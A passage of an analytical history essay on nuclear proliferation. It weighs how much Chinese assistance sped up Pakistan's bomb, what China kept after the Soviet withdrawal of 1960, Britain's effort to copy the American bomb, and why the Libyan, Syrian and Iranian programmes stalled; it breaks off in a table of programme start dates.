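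The National Security Archive's *The China-Pakistan Nuclear Connection Revealed* (2009) summarises A. Q. Khan's version of events, from papers that *The Washington Post* reported that year. In his account, Mao Zedong and Bhutto set the terms of China's help at a meeting in 1976. That September, Khan went to Beijing with the Pakistani delegation to Mao's funeral and briefed Chinese nuclear officials on the enrichment technology he had stolen. China's enrichment programme was lagging, and Pakistanis eventually helped to build a plant at Hanzhong.

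If this is right, China knew less than Pakistan about enrichment, Pakistan's hardest problem. That would also make American reports from the period hard to interpret. In June 1983 State Department analysts concluded that China had cooperated with Pakistan on producing fissile material, and the CIA wrote of Chinese "involvement" in Pakistani enrichment. Burr thinks the CIA was probably referring to centrifuge technology that Pakistan had shared with China. The Wisconsin Project's *Bombs from Beijing* reports that Chinese scientists were still at Kahuta in 1984, helping Pakistan to make weapon-grade uranium, but they could equally have gone there to learn.

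The evidence that China helped with the weapon design is much better. In 1979 the CIA had only soft evidence and called the extent of the cooperation uncertain. By June 1982 the Americans had new information, apparently from British intelligence, that China had played a significant part in the design. President Reagan's envoy, Vernon Walters, first met Pakistan's ruler, General Zia-ul-Haq, that summer and wrote afterwards that Zia either did not know the facts or was a superb and patriotic liar. In October Walters showed Zia drawings of Chinese-influenced weapon designs that American intelligence had obtained. Zia replied that Pakistan was doing nothing in the nuclear weapons field.

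Physical evidence turned up two decades later, when Libya gave up its weapons programme in late 2003 and handed over a set of bomb designs it had bought through Khan's network. The main documents were in English, but some of the papers were in Chinese. Many were copies of copies, and a few important parts were missing. Warrick and Slevin (2004) reported in *Libyan Arms Designs Traced Back to China* that the device resembled one China had tested in the 1960s, and that notes among the papers suggested Chinese experts had advised Pakistani scientists for several years. The papers are strong evidence that a Chinese design reached Pakistan, but they do not establish when it arrived or how much Pakistan's own designers relied on it.

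Feroz Khan dates the transfer to 1981. The American suspicions of 1979 suggest that some of the information may have come earlier.

### Evidence for the uranium

The claim that China gave Pakistan bomb fuel rests much more heavily on A. Q. Khan. In a letter to his wife, said to date from 2004, he wrote that China had provided drawings of the weapon, 50 kilograms of enriched uranium and 15 tons of uranium hexafluoride, the compound that centrifuges process. Ten tons of the hexafluoride were natural uranium and five were enriched to 3 percent. *Eating Grass* follows his account closely and adds that the 50 kilograms were enough for two bombs. According to Khan, Pakistan stored the Chinese material until 1985, then offered to return it because it had learned to enrich its own. He said China let Pakistan keep it in gratitude for Pakistan's help with centrifuges, and his laboratory promptly made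 it into cores for two weapons.

A reviewer for the Arms Control Association called A. Q. Khan the least reliable source on these events. Khan confessed in 2004 to selling nuclear secrets and later retracted the confession, according to Dawn. At the time of the letter he was in disgrace for dealing in nuclear technology, so he had a motive to point out that governments had dealt in it too.

Feroz Khan's book is more careful, but the same reviewer described it as semi-official. Pakistani authorities checked his questions in advance and let him interview only retired officials. He also warns that veterans of the country's two rival nuclear organisations, the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission and A. Q. Khan's laboratories, tend to play down each other's achievements.

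There are still reasons to believe the story. Khan had little to gain by inventing a gift that makes his own enrichment plant look late, though the story does let him credit his laboratory with two of the earliest weapons. Mian and colleagues also report that Pakistan apparently received the 50 kilograms and the 15 tons, which they date to 1982. They finished revising their article four months before the *Post* published Khan's account, so the story was already circulating, but it may have reached them indirectly from Khan.

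The best independent support for the uranium gift comes from the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service. In December 1985 one of its sources claimed that Pakistan, with Chinese assistance, had produced an atomic weapon in early October. The agency had received similar reports and was trying to confirm them. The date fits Khan's account of what happened to the Chinese uranium, and the source made the claim almost twenty years before Khan wrote his letter. But in July 1986 the State Department assessed that Pakistan did not possess a device. Both could be true if Pakistan had made the parts but not assembled them. China probably did give Pakistan the uranium, but this is less certain than the transfer of the design.

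Chinese denials are weak evidence either way. In 1980 Deng Xiaoping told the American defence secretary that China opposed Pakistan's nuclear programme. In late 1982 Chinese officials would not give the American embassy a clear answer when it asked whether they were helping Pakistan to make a bomb. In January 1984 Premier Zhao Ziyang said in a toast at the White House that China did not help other countries to develop nuclear weapons. He spoke in the present tense, so his statement did not cover what China had done in 1981 or 1982. American officials got a private assurance that he had meant the future as well, but they never got it in writing.

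### Magnets, plutonium and missiles

The best-documented Chinese transfer came in 1995, long after Pakistan's first weapons. A Chinese firm sold Pakistan ring magnets, which are centrifuge parts, for use in plants that the IAEA did not inspect. The Congressional Research Service's *Chinese Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* notes that some Chinese transfers to Pakistan may have broken American law or the NPT, which China joined in 1992. The Clinton administration decided that sanctions were not warranted. One explanation for the sale is that the Chinese government could no longer keep track of everything its companies sold. If so, the sale was closer to illicit procurement than to help from the Chinese government.

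American protests over the magnets and a special industrial furnace led China to pledge in May 1996 not to assist uninspected nuclear facilities. A reporter for *The Washington Times* later published intercepts suggesting that a Chinese state company was still making deals with Pakistan a few months after the pledge, though it is unclear whether the deals went through. In 1997 the Clinton administration told Congress that it had no direct evidence of transfers since May 1996.

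Kahuta had been making weapon-grade uranium for about nine years when the magnets were sold, so the magnets cannot have brought the first bomb forward. They may have helped Pakistan replace worn machines or add new ones.

China's role in plutonium production is harder to establish. In December 1976 Canada stopped supplying fuel, heavy water and spare parts to the Karachi reactor. Feroz Khan writes that Bhutto then made a deal in which China helped to keep the reactor running and in return got a close look at Western technology. That was civil assistance to an inspected plant. Munir Ahmad Khan, the head of the Pakistani commission, insisted that his country had done everything itself for the military reactor at Khushab. Feroz Khan names a consortium of twenty Pakistani companies, but he also mentions special aluminium tubes and boron from West Germany. In late 1992 American officials were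 still complaining about China's continuing activities with Pakistan's weapons programme, but the paper that records this is too heavily censored to show what the activities were.

Any Chinese help at Khushab would have affected only the later arsenal. Mian and colleagues think the first batch of fuel could have come out of the reactor in 1999 and been reprocessed in 2000. Mian (2022) writes in *Pakistan* that the country has since built three more such reactors and relies increasingly on plutonium weapons, which are lighter and more compact than its early uranium ones.

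China's help with missiles also came in this later period. Reports that China had shipped complete short-range missiles to Pakistan began in the early 1990s, but the Congressional Research Service noted that the American government had not formally concluded that it did. The evidence that China supplied parts and know-how is stronger, and that help has lasted longer. The State Department reported that Chinese entities were still supplying Pakistan's missile programme in 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China*.

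### Which transfers saved time?

Pakistan Today's *China provided nuclear weapons designs to Pakistan* reports that CIA analysts wrote in 1983 that Pakistan could develop a weapon even without Chinese help. They added that Chinese design and test data might be crucial to Pakistan's confidence in a weapon it had not tested.

The timetable supports them. Pakistan held its first cold test in March 1983 but did not have enough of its own bomb fuel until about 1986. Its designers could have taken three years longer without delaying the first weapon, so the Chinese drawings saved time on it only if Pakistan would have needed more than three extra years without them. Kroenig reports the view that Pakistan would have had great difficulty without them. But Warrick and Slevin write that Pakistan's first test in 1998 used a more modern design than the one in the Libyan papers, so its designers were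 clearly capable of more than copying. They may have gained that ability from years of work on the Chinese drawings.

The 50 kilograms of uranium from China were what Pakistan's programme most needed, but Pakistan apparently left the material in storage for three or four years. If Khan's laboratory made it into weapon cores in 1985, the gift saved about a year compared with waiting for Kahuta to produce enough uranium.

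Chinese help was probably worth more as insurance. From the cold test of 1983 onwards, Pakistan had a design it had reason to trust and enough fuel for two bombs. In an emergency it could presumably have assembled them within months, about three years before Kahuta could have supplied the fuel. Pakistan had good reason to want such a reserve. Israel bombed Iraq's reactor in June 1981, and that September American intelligence assessed whether India might do the same to Pakistan. An attack that destroyed Kahuta would have ended the domestic supply for years, but 50 kilograms of metal stored elsewhere might have survived. Pakistan never had to use this reserve, so it does not appear in any count of years to the first weapon.

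China's fifteen tons of hexafluoride contained about ten tons of uranium. Mian and colleagues estimate that Pakistan itself produced about 23 tons a year from 1980, so China supplied less than half a year's production. The five tons already enriched to 3 percent were the useful part, since most of the work of making bomb fuel goes into the early stages of enrichment. This could have saved months for a plant with start-up problems, or possibly a year or two if Pakistan was also having trouble making its own hexafluoride. Mian and colleagues see signs that Pakistan enriched some reprocessed uranium, possibly from China, early on, so it may have fed Chinese material into its centrifuges.

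### From a first weapon to a dependable arsenal

Most dates for Pakistan's first weapon reflect politics as well as engineering. President Reagan had to certify to Congress every year that Pakistan possessed no nuclear device, and Zia had promised not to embarrass him. Keeping the parts in separate boxes let both men maintain that Pakistan had no device. The fairest finishing date is therefore the year when Pakistan had the fuel and a working design and could have assembled a device quickly, which was 1985 if Khan's account is true.

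Much later, Pakistan acquired a dependable arsenal, meaning several bombs that aircraft could carry to their targets and that commanders trusted to explode. In July 1982, American intelligence expected that Pakistan could have five to ten uranium weapons by the end of 1986. Burr writes that Pakistan barely had one weapon in 1987, and had none that a fighter jet could deliver in practice until 1995.

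The table compares the actual programme with two imaginary ones, in which Pakistan has Khan's centrifuge designs and its Western suppliers but gets nothing from China.

| Stage | With Chinese help | Without it, if things go well | Without it, if things go badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working design | 1983 | 1985 | 1989 |
| Fuel for a first weapon | 1985 | 1986 | 1988 |
| First weapon possible | 1985 | 1986 | 1989 |
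| Time saved on the first weapon | – | about 1 year | about 4 years |
| Dependable arsenal | 1995 | 1997 | 2003 |
| Time saved on the arsenal | – | about 2 years | about 8 years |

In the favourable case, Kahuta produces its first bomb fuel when it really did. The designers need two extra years, but this does not delay the bomb because they are still waiting for the fuel. In the unfavourable case, the lack of Chinese uranium and advice delays Kahuta by two years. The designers take six years longer and finish after the fuel is ready, so their work determines when Pakistan has a bomb.

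Chinese help could also have saved no time. If Khan made up the story that China gave Pakistan bomb fuel, or if Pakistan left the fuel in storage, the first weapon had to wait for fuel from Kahuta in 1986 or 1987, with or without China. A fair estimate of the time saved on the first weapon is therefore between zero and about four years. The lower half of that range seems more likely, because the upper half would be right only if Pakistan's designers were much less capable than the CIA believed.

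The range for the arsenal depends mostly on testing. Pakistan could not easily test in the 1980s because Congress had made American aid conditional on its not doing so. A design that China had already tested let Pakistan build up a stock of weapons without testing them itself. Without that design, in the favourable case, Pakistan would have tested soon after the United States suspended aid in 1990 for reasons other than testing, and would have spent two years on the tests and corrections. In the unfavourable case, it would have waited until India tested in May 1998, as it actually did, then discovered faults and spent five years correcting them and fitting the bomb to aircraft.

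Both cases assume that Pakistani commanders would have insisted on a test, but they might not have. Israel was prepared to rely on a design it had never tested. If Pakistan had done the same, the Chinese design would have saved much less than eight years, and perhaps nothing.

If a dependable arsenal includes missiles, Chinese help saved Pakistan more time, though probably not many more years. Pakistan also bought missile technology from North Korea in the 1990s, and would presumably have bought more if China had refused to help.

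## What remains when a patron withdraws?

Before China helped Pakistan, it received help from the Soviet Union, which trained Chinese physicists and supplied most of an enrichment plant in the 1950s. The Soviet Union then stopped helping and had called its experts home by August 1960. In 1946, the United States ended the cooperation with Britain that had produced the first atomic bombs. Britain still tested a bomb in October 1952, and China did so in October 1964.

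The British and Chinese programmes were both secret, but neither broke a treaty. The NPT did not exist yet, and China refused to join the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, the British government did not publicly mention its decision to build a bomb until May 1948, and then only obliquely. No inspectors had a right to visit either country, which made it easier for both governments to move thousands of people into the work after the foreign help ended.

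### The Soviet promises

Mao Zedong asked for nuclear help when the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, visited Beijing in October 1954. *Between Aid and Restriction* (Shen and Xia, 2012) uses Chinese and Russian archives to reconstruct what followed. Khrushchev was taken aback and advised Mao to spend the money on the economy, but he offered a small research reactor. Between 1955 and 1958 the two governments signed six agreements, on uranium mining, nuclear physics, nuclear industry and finally weapons.

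In the weapons agreement of 15 October 1957, the Soviet Union promised enrichment equipment, uranium hexafluoride to start the plant, sample missiles, and a teaching model of an atomic bomb with its blueprints. A supplementary agreement in September 1958 scheduled the projects for completion in 1959 or 1960.

In *China Builds the Bomb* (1988), John Lewis and Xue Litai argued that the Soviet Union was generous to China because it needed Chinese uranium. Shen and Xia reject this because the Soviet Union gave up its investment in Chinese uranium mining in 1956. They think Khrushchev was repaying Mao for support against rivals in Moscow. If they are right, the help was never very secure, because Khrushchev would need Mao less once he had beaten those rivals.

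Soviet help had limits even while relations were good. Soviet weapons specialists lectured to the Chinese about a 1951 bomb design, and each could discuss only the part he was responsible for. The first missiles the Soviets sent were a type their army had already retired. Marshal Nie Rongzhen, who directed China's advanced weapons research, complained that the Soviets wanted China to copy outdated equipment and stay well behind.

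Nie thought the Soviets had kept to the agreements until the middle of 1958. That summer China shelled Jinmen, an island held by the government in Taiwan, without consulting Moscow. China then withheld an unexploded American missile that Soviet engineers wanted to examine. Soviet officials began to criticise the storeroom China had built for the bomb model. By one later account, the model sat in sealed railway cars for about six months because nobody in Moscow would give the order to send it.

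On 20 June 1959 the Soviet leadership wrote to China that it was suspending the delivery because news of it might wreck the test-ban talks with the United States and Britain. It offered to reconsider in two years, adding that China would need at least that long to produce fissile material and would have no use for the weapon data before then. This argument was partly an excuse, but it was also sensible, because producing fissile material was on the critical path.

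Five Soviet experts who were installing equipment at the Lanzhou enrichment plant left on 8 July 1960, and by 23 August all the others in the Chinese nuclear industry had gone too. The experts took important blueprints with them, although some left documents with their Chinese colleagues.

### What China had and what it lacked

The Soviet Union had promised to help with 30 nuclear industrial projects, and by September 1960 nine were complete. Nine others had to shut down for lack of Soviet equipment and materials. Shen and Xia add that Chinese engineers often had to restart projects from the beginning because they had not yet mastered the technology.

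The totals do not separate projects that mattered for the first bomb from those that did not. An official Chinese history from 1987 is more helpful. The American government's Foreign Broadcast Information Service published parts of it in English as *Selections From 'China Today'* (1988). The table combines the history's account with Shen and Xia's.

| Part of the programme | Position when the experts left | What China did next |
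|---|---|---|
| Research reactor and cyclotron | Working since 1958 | Used the same institute's instruments for bomb research |
| Lanzhou enrichment plant | Basically complete, with most of its equipment | Finished it and learned to run it |
| Uranium hexafluoride for Lanzhou | Promised but not supplied | Made its own |
| Plutonium-producing reactor | A hole in the ground and a concrete base | Stopped construction for a time |
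| Reprocessing plant | No agreed design | Stopped construction for a time, but continued research |
| Bomb model and blueprints | Refused in 1959 | Designed its own bomb |

China concentrated on uranium, the route for which the Soviets had left the most behind. The Defence Horizon Journal's *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* dates this choice to April 1960, a few months before the experts went home, and attributes it mainly to slow progress at the plutonium site. The withdrawal probably confirmed a decision China had already made.

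The Lanzhou plant still took another three and a half years to produce highly enriched uranium that met specifications. Its main machinery consisted of several thousand pieces connected by kilometres of pipe, and the Chinese staff had no practical experience of such a plant. They wrote their own operating procedures and rehearsed accidents before starting it. Preparatory trials inside the plant began in December 1961, and the first uranium that met specifications came out on 14 January 1964. Liu Yangqiong and Liu Jifeng, two Chinese scholars quoted by Shen and Xia, list the enrichment plant among the technologies that the Soviets did not really transfer. They seem to mean that China received the machines without the knowledge needed to make them.

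The missing hexafluoride was a smaller problem. Two research institutes built makeshift facilities while builders continued work on the proper factory. The makeshift facilities produced usable hexafluoride in trials in December 1960, about four months after the last Soviet expert left and a year before Lanzhou began its own trials. Staff for the factory also trained there. China evidently lost little or no time, although it must have used chemists who could have done other work.

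The bomb model probably mattered less than either government thought. Chinese scientists began to explore bomb design in early 1960, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024). According to the official history, they understood the basic theory and the main experimental methods by the end of 1962, when Lanzhou was still a year away from producing uranium for a bomb. A Soviet model would have saved them much work, but they would still have had to wait for the uranium. In September 1964 Premier Zhou Enlai was still asking Mao whether to test that autumn, the next spring or later, so the exact test date was partly a political choice.

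The break itself seems to have delayed China by one or two years. If the Soviet experts had stayed, and if two years had been enough, China would have had bomb fuel in mid-1961. It got the fuel about two and a half years later. The break is unlikely to have caused a longer delay than that, because the Soviets had said "at least" two years and China's own policies were also slowing the work. In 1958 Mao began the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to collectivise agriculture that caused a famine. The Nuclear Museum reports that work at the main weapons base slowed almost to a halt, and that an order to make Soviet equipment "more Chinese" made things worse.

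Shen and Xia conclude that China could not have tested a bomb in 1964 without the Soviet agreements. Their conclusion is hard to dispute, given where the uranium came from.

### What Britain's scientists brought home

When its partnership with the United States ended, Britain had experienced people but no plants for making bomb fuel. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Britain, had argued that an atomic bomb was feasible, and for a while British research led the field. By 1942 the Americans were ahead. The Nuclear Museum quotes a senior British official, Michael Perrin, predicting that they would "completely outstrip us". More than twenty scientists from Britain went on to work at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory in New Mexico, several of them in central roles. The factories that made the bomb fuel were in the United States. In 1946 Congress ended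 the collaboration by passing the Atomic Energy Act, and the British had to leave their written records behind.

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, by the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), examines what a state loses when its patron withdraws. MacKenzie (1996) reprinted the article almost unchanged in *Knowing Machines*. Its everyday example of tacit knowledge is riding a bicycle, which most people can do but nobody learns from a manual. If building a bomb depends on skill of this kind, a state with complete drawings of someone else's bomb will still have to rediscover much of how to make it.

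Britain tried to copy the American bomb. The Los Alamos veterans wrote a manual from memory, hoping to avoid repeating the laboratory's work. Klaus Fuchs was especially useful. Passing the same information to the Soviet Union had helped him remember it, and unlike his colleagues he had taken papers home.

The group could list the bomb's components and explain how it worked. But each of them had seen only part of the laboratory, and their knowledge of how to work plutonium metal was sketchy. They also had to repeat experiments because they had left behind the files containing the numerical results. In 1944 British planners had imagined a post-war atomic research establishment with fewer than 400 staff. By the start of 1952 the programme had more than 5,000, excluding industrial workers, and over 1,000 of them worked on weapons. Copying the bomb took five years, while developing the original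 had taken about three.

A lack of skill was only one reason for this. MacKenzie and Spinardi also cite the refusal of other parts of the British state to release skilled staff, and Britain's smaller budget for producing fissile material. Britain had to build its plants in any case, so the gaps in its knowledge of bomb-making may have added more to the staff it needed than to the time it took.

### How much does tacit knowledge explain?

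To gather direct evidence about skill, MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of nuclear weapons laboratories. New designers learned from older ones much as apprentices do, and took their computer results to colleagues with experience of real tests. Factory documents never specified everything, so workers filled the gaps from experience. In an article for The Independent, the two sociologists recalled that the physicist Eugene Wigner had advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy, but the laboratory ended up with several thousand staff.

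MacKenzie and Spinardi treat this testimony with caution. Some of it came from people campaigning against a ban on nuclear tests, who had an interest in stressing that experience was irreplaceable. Most of the designers had also worked on very refined weapons, in which small errors matter more than they do in a large, simple bomb.

The historical comparison does not settle how much first-hand experience matters. The Soviet Union also set out to copy the American bomb, working from Fuchs's description but with nobody who had been at Los Alamos. It took four years, a year less than Britain, which should have been faster if first-hand experience were decisive. The obvious explanation is that Stalin gave the project everything it asked for, but in that case the dates reflect priorities more than tacit knowledge. The Soviet record does support the weaker claim that copying is hard work. When Yuli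 Khariton, who led the bomb design, asked for 70 people, someone asked why he needed so many, but he eventually needed many times that number.

Even full access to documents did not guarantee success. The second American weapons laboratory, Livermore, opened in 1952 and could read whatever Los Alamos had written, yet its first three tests all failed or disappointed. Two of them, though, used an approach Livermore had chosen because it was new. MacKenzie and Spinardi also admit that every other country's first test seems to have worked, which counts against any strong version of their thesis.

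They listed China among the countries whose designers had no significant contact with an experienced team. The later archival work makes that look too simple, because one of the Soviet lecturers was Evgeny Negin, a leading designer at the main Soviet weapons laboratory. A course of lectures teaches far less than years at Los Alamos, but it must have helped Chinese scientists avoid some mistakes.

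China also kept many people with Soviet training. By the end of 1959, about 260 Chinese had trained in nuclear engineering and design. The physicist Wang Ganchang spent more than three years at the joint research institute at Dubna, near Moscow, and became its deputy director. A former head of the Institute of Physics in Beijing recalled that the institute had about 60 nuclear physicists when the chief Soviet adviser arrived in 1957 and 6,000 when he left in 1959. The second figure presumably includes all staff.

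When their patrons withdrew, China and Israel kept their trained people but not the patrons' documents, even though documents are much easier to copy than skills. A patron can lock up its files or take blueprints home, but it cannot make foreign engineers forget what they have learned, and it cannot easily take back a finished plant. China immediately lost the goods that had not been delivered and the chance to have its remaining questions answered. Israel had an easier time after de Gaulle's partial withdrawal in 1960 because the French engineers kept working.

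### Did the break help China?

Some Chinese leaders thought that losing Soviet help might benefit China. On 3 July 1960 Nie wrote to Mao that the Soviet stranglehold was infuriating but might spur China on. He said imported designs and equipment had let China master technology quickly but had also encouraged people to wait for help. Two weeks later Mao told a party meeting that if Khrushchev had given China advanced technology, the debt would have been hard to repay.

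The timetable gives this view some support. After the 1959 refusal, Zhou planned to spend eight years on the bomb, and China tested one in a little over five. In July 1961 the party's Central Committee ordered other ministries to give the nuclear programme 86 senior scientific and technical staff, along with factory directors, a mining team and the use of a Beijing hospital. The committee might not have diverted so much if Soviet advisers had still been there to solve problems.

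The hydrogen bomb is perhaps the best evidence for the value of learning alone. According to the dates in MacKenzie and Spinardi's table, China took three years to go from its first atomic test to its first thermonuclear one, the Soviet Union four, Britain five, the United States seven and France eight. China knew by 1964 that a hydrogen bomb could be built, which the Americans had not known when they started, but this can't by itself explain China's speed, because France knew it too and was the slowest of the five.

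Still, Nie was writing as the experts were leaving, and he was trying to raise morale rather than report results. China's government also had its own reasons to celebrate self-reliance in the official history. The order to make Soviet equipment "more Chinese" was a form of self-reliance, and it slowed the work. The scientists who did so well in the 1960s had also had Soviet teachers in the 1950s. The break probably did make China's leaders give the programme more people and attention, but this worked as well as it did because the enrichment plant at Lanzhou was already nearly finished.

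The timing was lucky for China. Aleksei Brezhnev, a secretary at the Soviet embassy, later called the refusal to send the bomb model a blunder, because it came too late to stop the programme and left Moscow without leverage. If Khrushchev had withdrawn Soviet help in the summer of 1958, when the two governments were still settling the details of the plants, China's programme would presumably have been delayed by much more than two years.

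## Why did some aided programmes still fail?

China finished its bomb after the Soviet Union had withdrawn its help, whereas Libya still had willing suppliers when it gave up in December 2003 without having enriched any uranium. Syria's reactor, which North Korea helped to build, was weeks or months from starting up when Israel destroyed it in September 2007. Iran first bought centrifuge technology in about 1987 and did not enrich uranium on any scale until 2006. Of the three states that dealt with A. Q. Khan's smuggling network (Iran, Libya and North Korea), only North Korea has built a bomb.

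Researchers have blamed leaders who interfered with their scientists' work, governments too weak to run a large project, and even the foreign help itself. A simpler possibility is that other states stopped these programmes before they could finish, or that the aided states' leaders never wanted the bomb badly enough.

### Who stood behind Khan?

Khan's network got its know-how from one source and its equipment from many workshops. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008), an overview of Libya's programme, lists thirteen countries from which companies or individuals supplied equipment, including Germany, Japan, Malaysia, South Africa and Switzerland. Members of the network also held instructions for making weapon parts, and kept much of their sensitive information in computer files that were easy to copy.

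Nobody has established how far the Pakistani government supported the sales. General Aslam Beg, a former army chief, has claimed that Pakistan wanted to limit American influence by strengthening America's enemies. The government denies authorising anything. Khan said at different times that he had permission and that the network acted without his active participation. None of them has offered proof. The Carnegie Endowment (2010) reported that David Albright, a physicist who tracks secret nuclear programmes, thought the centrifuge transfers to North Korea had some higher-level support, while those to Libya and most of those to Iran did not.

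Kroenig treats all three cases as help from the Pakistani state. If he is wrong and Albright is right, North Korea had the backing of the Pakistani state, but Libya had only a supplier. But Libya had so many other problems that state backing might not have saved its programme.

### Libya's unfinished centrifuges

Libya had money and plenty of uranium. The Soviet Union built it a research centre at Tajura with a 10-megawatt reactor, which started up in 1981. Around then, a foreign expert began helping Libyan technicians develop a centrifuge. When the expert left in 1992, they still had no working centrifuge.

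Khan offered to sell Libya centrifuge technology in January 1984. A Libyan official turned him down because the country lacked the people and industry to use it. By 1991 Libya had changed its mind and bought drawings and some components, which it later considered poor value. A United Nations embargo stopped the rest of the deal in 1992, and much of the equipment stayed in storage in Dubai. Some of it went to Iranian scientists instead.

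Libya went back to the network in 1995. Two years later it received 20 assembled centrifuges of an early type, the L-1, and parts for another 200. By Libya's account, its technicians first successfully tested a single machine in October 2000. They then started linking machines into cascades, which enrich uranium in stages. They had not completed any by April 2002, when Libya decided to move the equipment for security reasons.

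Meanwhile Libya had received two samples of a more advanced centrifuge, the L-2, and ordered 5,000 of them. It later doubled the order. Parts began to arrive in bulk in December 2002, but the network never delivered the rotors, which a centrifuge needs to enrich uranium.

Enrichment was only one of the gaps:

| Task | What Libya obtained | How far it got |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium concentrate | 2,263 tonnes from Niger | Kept in storage |
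| Uranium hexafluoride | About 2 tonnes ready-made, and a conversion plant that was not designed to make it | The plant never ran |
| Enrichment | L-1 machines and parts, and L-2 parts without rotors | No complete cascade |
| Reprocessing | Detailed but incomplete drawings | No site chosen |
| Weapon design | Papers from the network | No work done, by Libya's account |

If the rotors had arrived in 2003, Libya would next have run short of hexafluoride. It had discussed buying 20 tonnes but received only two, which held well under one bomb's worth of uranium-235. After that, it would have needed people who could make a weapon, and the IAEA concluded that Libya could not design or manufacture a weapon's components.

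Much of this history depends on what Libyan officials told inspectors. The IAEA judged most of their account "not inconsistent" with its own findings, a phrase it uses when it has too little information to confirm a statement. The officials had a motive to make the programme look harmless, but the finding that rotors were missing does not depend on their word, since the inspectors also examined the equipment and the shipping and payment records.

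In October 2003 Germany and Italy diverted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, and on 19 December Libya renounced the programme. The seizure probably hurried the decision, but it can't have been the only cause, because Libyan envoys had been talking to British and American officials since March. *Intelligence and Policy Community Cooperation in the Libya WMD Disarmament Case* describes a decision that "evolved fitfully", and credits American and British policy with bringing it about.

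### Syria's reactor and how it came to light

North Korean nuclear specialists were meeting senior Syrian officials by about 1997, though American intelligence understood this only when it reviewed its files in 2001. Also in 2001, Syria began building a reactor at al-Kibar, near the Euphrates in its eastern desert. In 2002, North Korea was buying equipment for an undisclosed site in Syria.

*Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008) describes how American intelligence found the reactor. By 2005 officials had indications that Syria and North Korea were working on a joint project somewhere in the region. Satellite pictures showed a large building, but not what it was for. It had no visible cooling system or large electricity supply, and the builders had added thin walls and a light roof to disguise an outline much like that of North Korea's reactor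 at Yongbyon. In the spring of 2007 the Americans obtained dozens of photographs taken on the ground, some inside the building and some from before the false walls went up. They matched the windows and ducts in these photographs to those in the satellite pictures.

The officials said that North Korea had done it for cash. They had considered whether North Korea was hiding its own reactor in Syria, and decided that it was not. *Proliferation Rings*, by Braun and Chyba (2004), had called such trade in nuclear technology between developing countries "second-tier" proliferation.

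The officials were certain that the building was a reactor. At the time of the strike, they had only medium confidence that North Koreans were helping to build it, though this rose afterwards. They had low confidence that Syria wanted the plutonium for weapons, because they had found no reprocessing plant and no work on a weapon. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2008), issued the same day, said more strongly that the administration had "good reason to believe" that the reactor was not for peaceful purposes. The officials believed this too, but they inferred it from the building, since they could think of no other use for such a reactor.

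Bashar al-Assad's government flattened the site and told inspectors that the building had been a missile facility. It also argued that the site could not have been nuclear, since Syria lacked the skilled people and the region lacked electricity and treated water. The IAEA rejected this in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011) and called the building "very likely" a reactor.

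The matter rested there until Assad fell in December 2024. *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA* (Davenport, 2026) reports that the new government told the IAEA about a hidden store of nuclear material in July 2026. Inspectors had to tear down walls to reach it, the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said in *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says* (ABC News, 2026). According to a confidential report described in *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran* (Murphy, 2026), they confirmed about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, including 55 tonnes in fuel rods, and established that Syria had made the reactor's fuel domestically. North Korea's reactor takes about 50 tonnes of fuel, so Syria probably had a full first load. The uranium's origin is still unclear, and Britain's representative asked for further updates on it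 in *Syria* (Farrey, 2026).

These finds show where Syria would have got its fuel, which American officials could not tell reporters in 2008. They do not show where Syria would have separated the plutonium, which the officials could not explain either. The IAEA says Syria should have declared the reactor, the fuel plant and the store, but it does not list a reprocessing plant. At the output assumed for Dimona, a 25-megawatt reactor would make perhaps 6 kilograms of plutonium a year, roughly enough for one bomb, but Syria would have needed somewhere to separate it from the spent fuel.

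North Korean help must have saved Syria years on the reactor. Syria had never built anything like it, yet it took about six years to build, as Dimona did with French firms in charge. But Syria never got a bomb, so there is no date to compare with an unaided programme's, and the time saved on the bomb is undefined.

### Iran and North Korea

The Arms Control Association's *Libya Adds New Pieces to Its Nuclear History* notes that Khan sold Iran the same early centrifuge he sold Libya, the P-1 (Libya's L-1). Iran made its first deal in about 1987 and bought drawings and parts for several hundred machines in the mid-1990s. China agreed to build a plant at Isfahan to turn uranium concentrate into hexafluoride. It withdrew in 1997 under American pressure, but Iran kept the designs and built the plant itself. In April 2006 Iran announced that it had enriched uranium to the low level that power reactors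 use.

That was 19 years after the first purchase. Some of the delay came from Iran suspending enrichment for most of late 2003 to early 2006 while it negotiated with Britain, France and Germany. Even without those two years or so, Iran took longer to reach low enrichment than Pakistan took to get from its stolen drawings to bomb fuel.

Yet Iran did eventually master the technology. By June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites, it had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent. Murphy reports that this would be enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. Iran has not built one, but inability to enrich uranium is no longer the reason. According to one of the officials in the Syria briefing, American intelligence concluded that Iran had also run a secret programme to design a warhead and then halted it. Iran belongs among the slow programmes,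 and perhaps the hesitant ones, but it is hard to call it a technical failure.

North Korea bought from Khan and succeeded, but his help can have done little to bring its first bomb forward. That bomb used plutonium from the Yongbyon reactor, which had been running since 1986, before the centrifuge deals of the 1990s. The reactor followed a British type, Calder Hall, whose design had been public for many years. North Korea had already done the hardest work, by the plutonium route, before it dealt with Khan. The centrifuges gave it a second source of bomb fuel.

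### Have weapons programmes become slower?

These four programmes are part of a longer trend. In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, the political scientist Jacques Hymans counts 17 states that launched a dedicated effort to build a nuclear explosive. All seven projects that began before 1970 succeeded, taking about seven years on average. Only three of the ten that began later had succeeded when he wrote, and those three took about 17 years on average.

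| Project | Start | Years | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libya | 1970 | 33 | Abandoned |
| South Korea | 1970 | 8 | Abandoned |
| Pakistan | 1972 | 18 | Succeeded |
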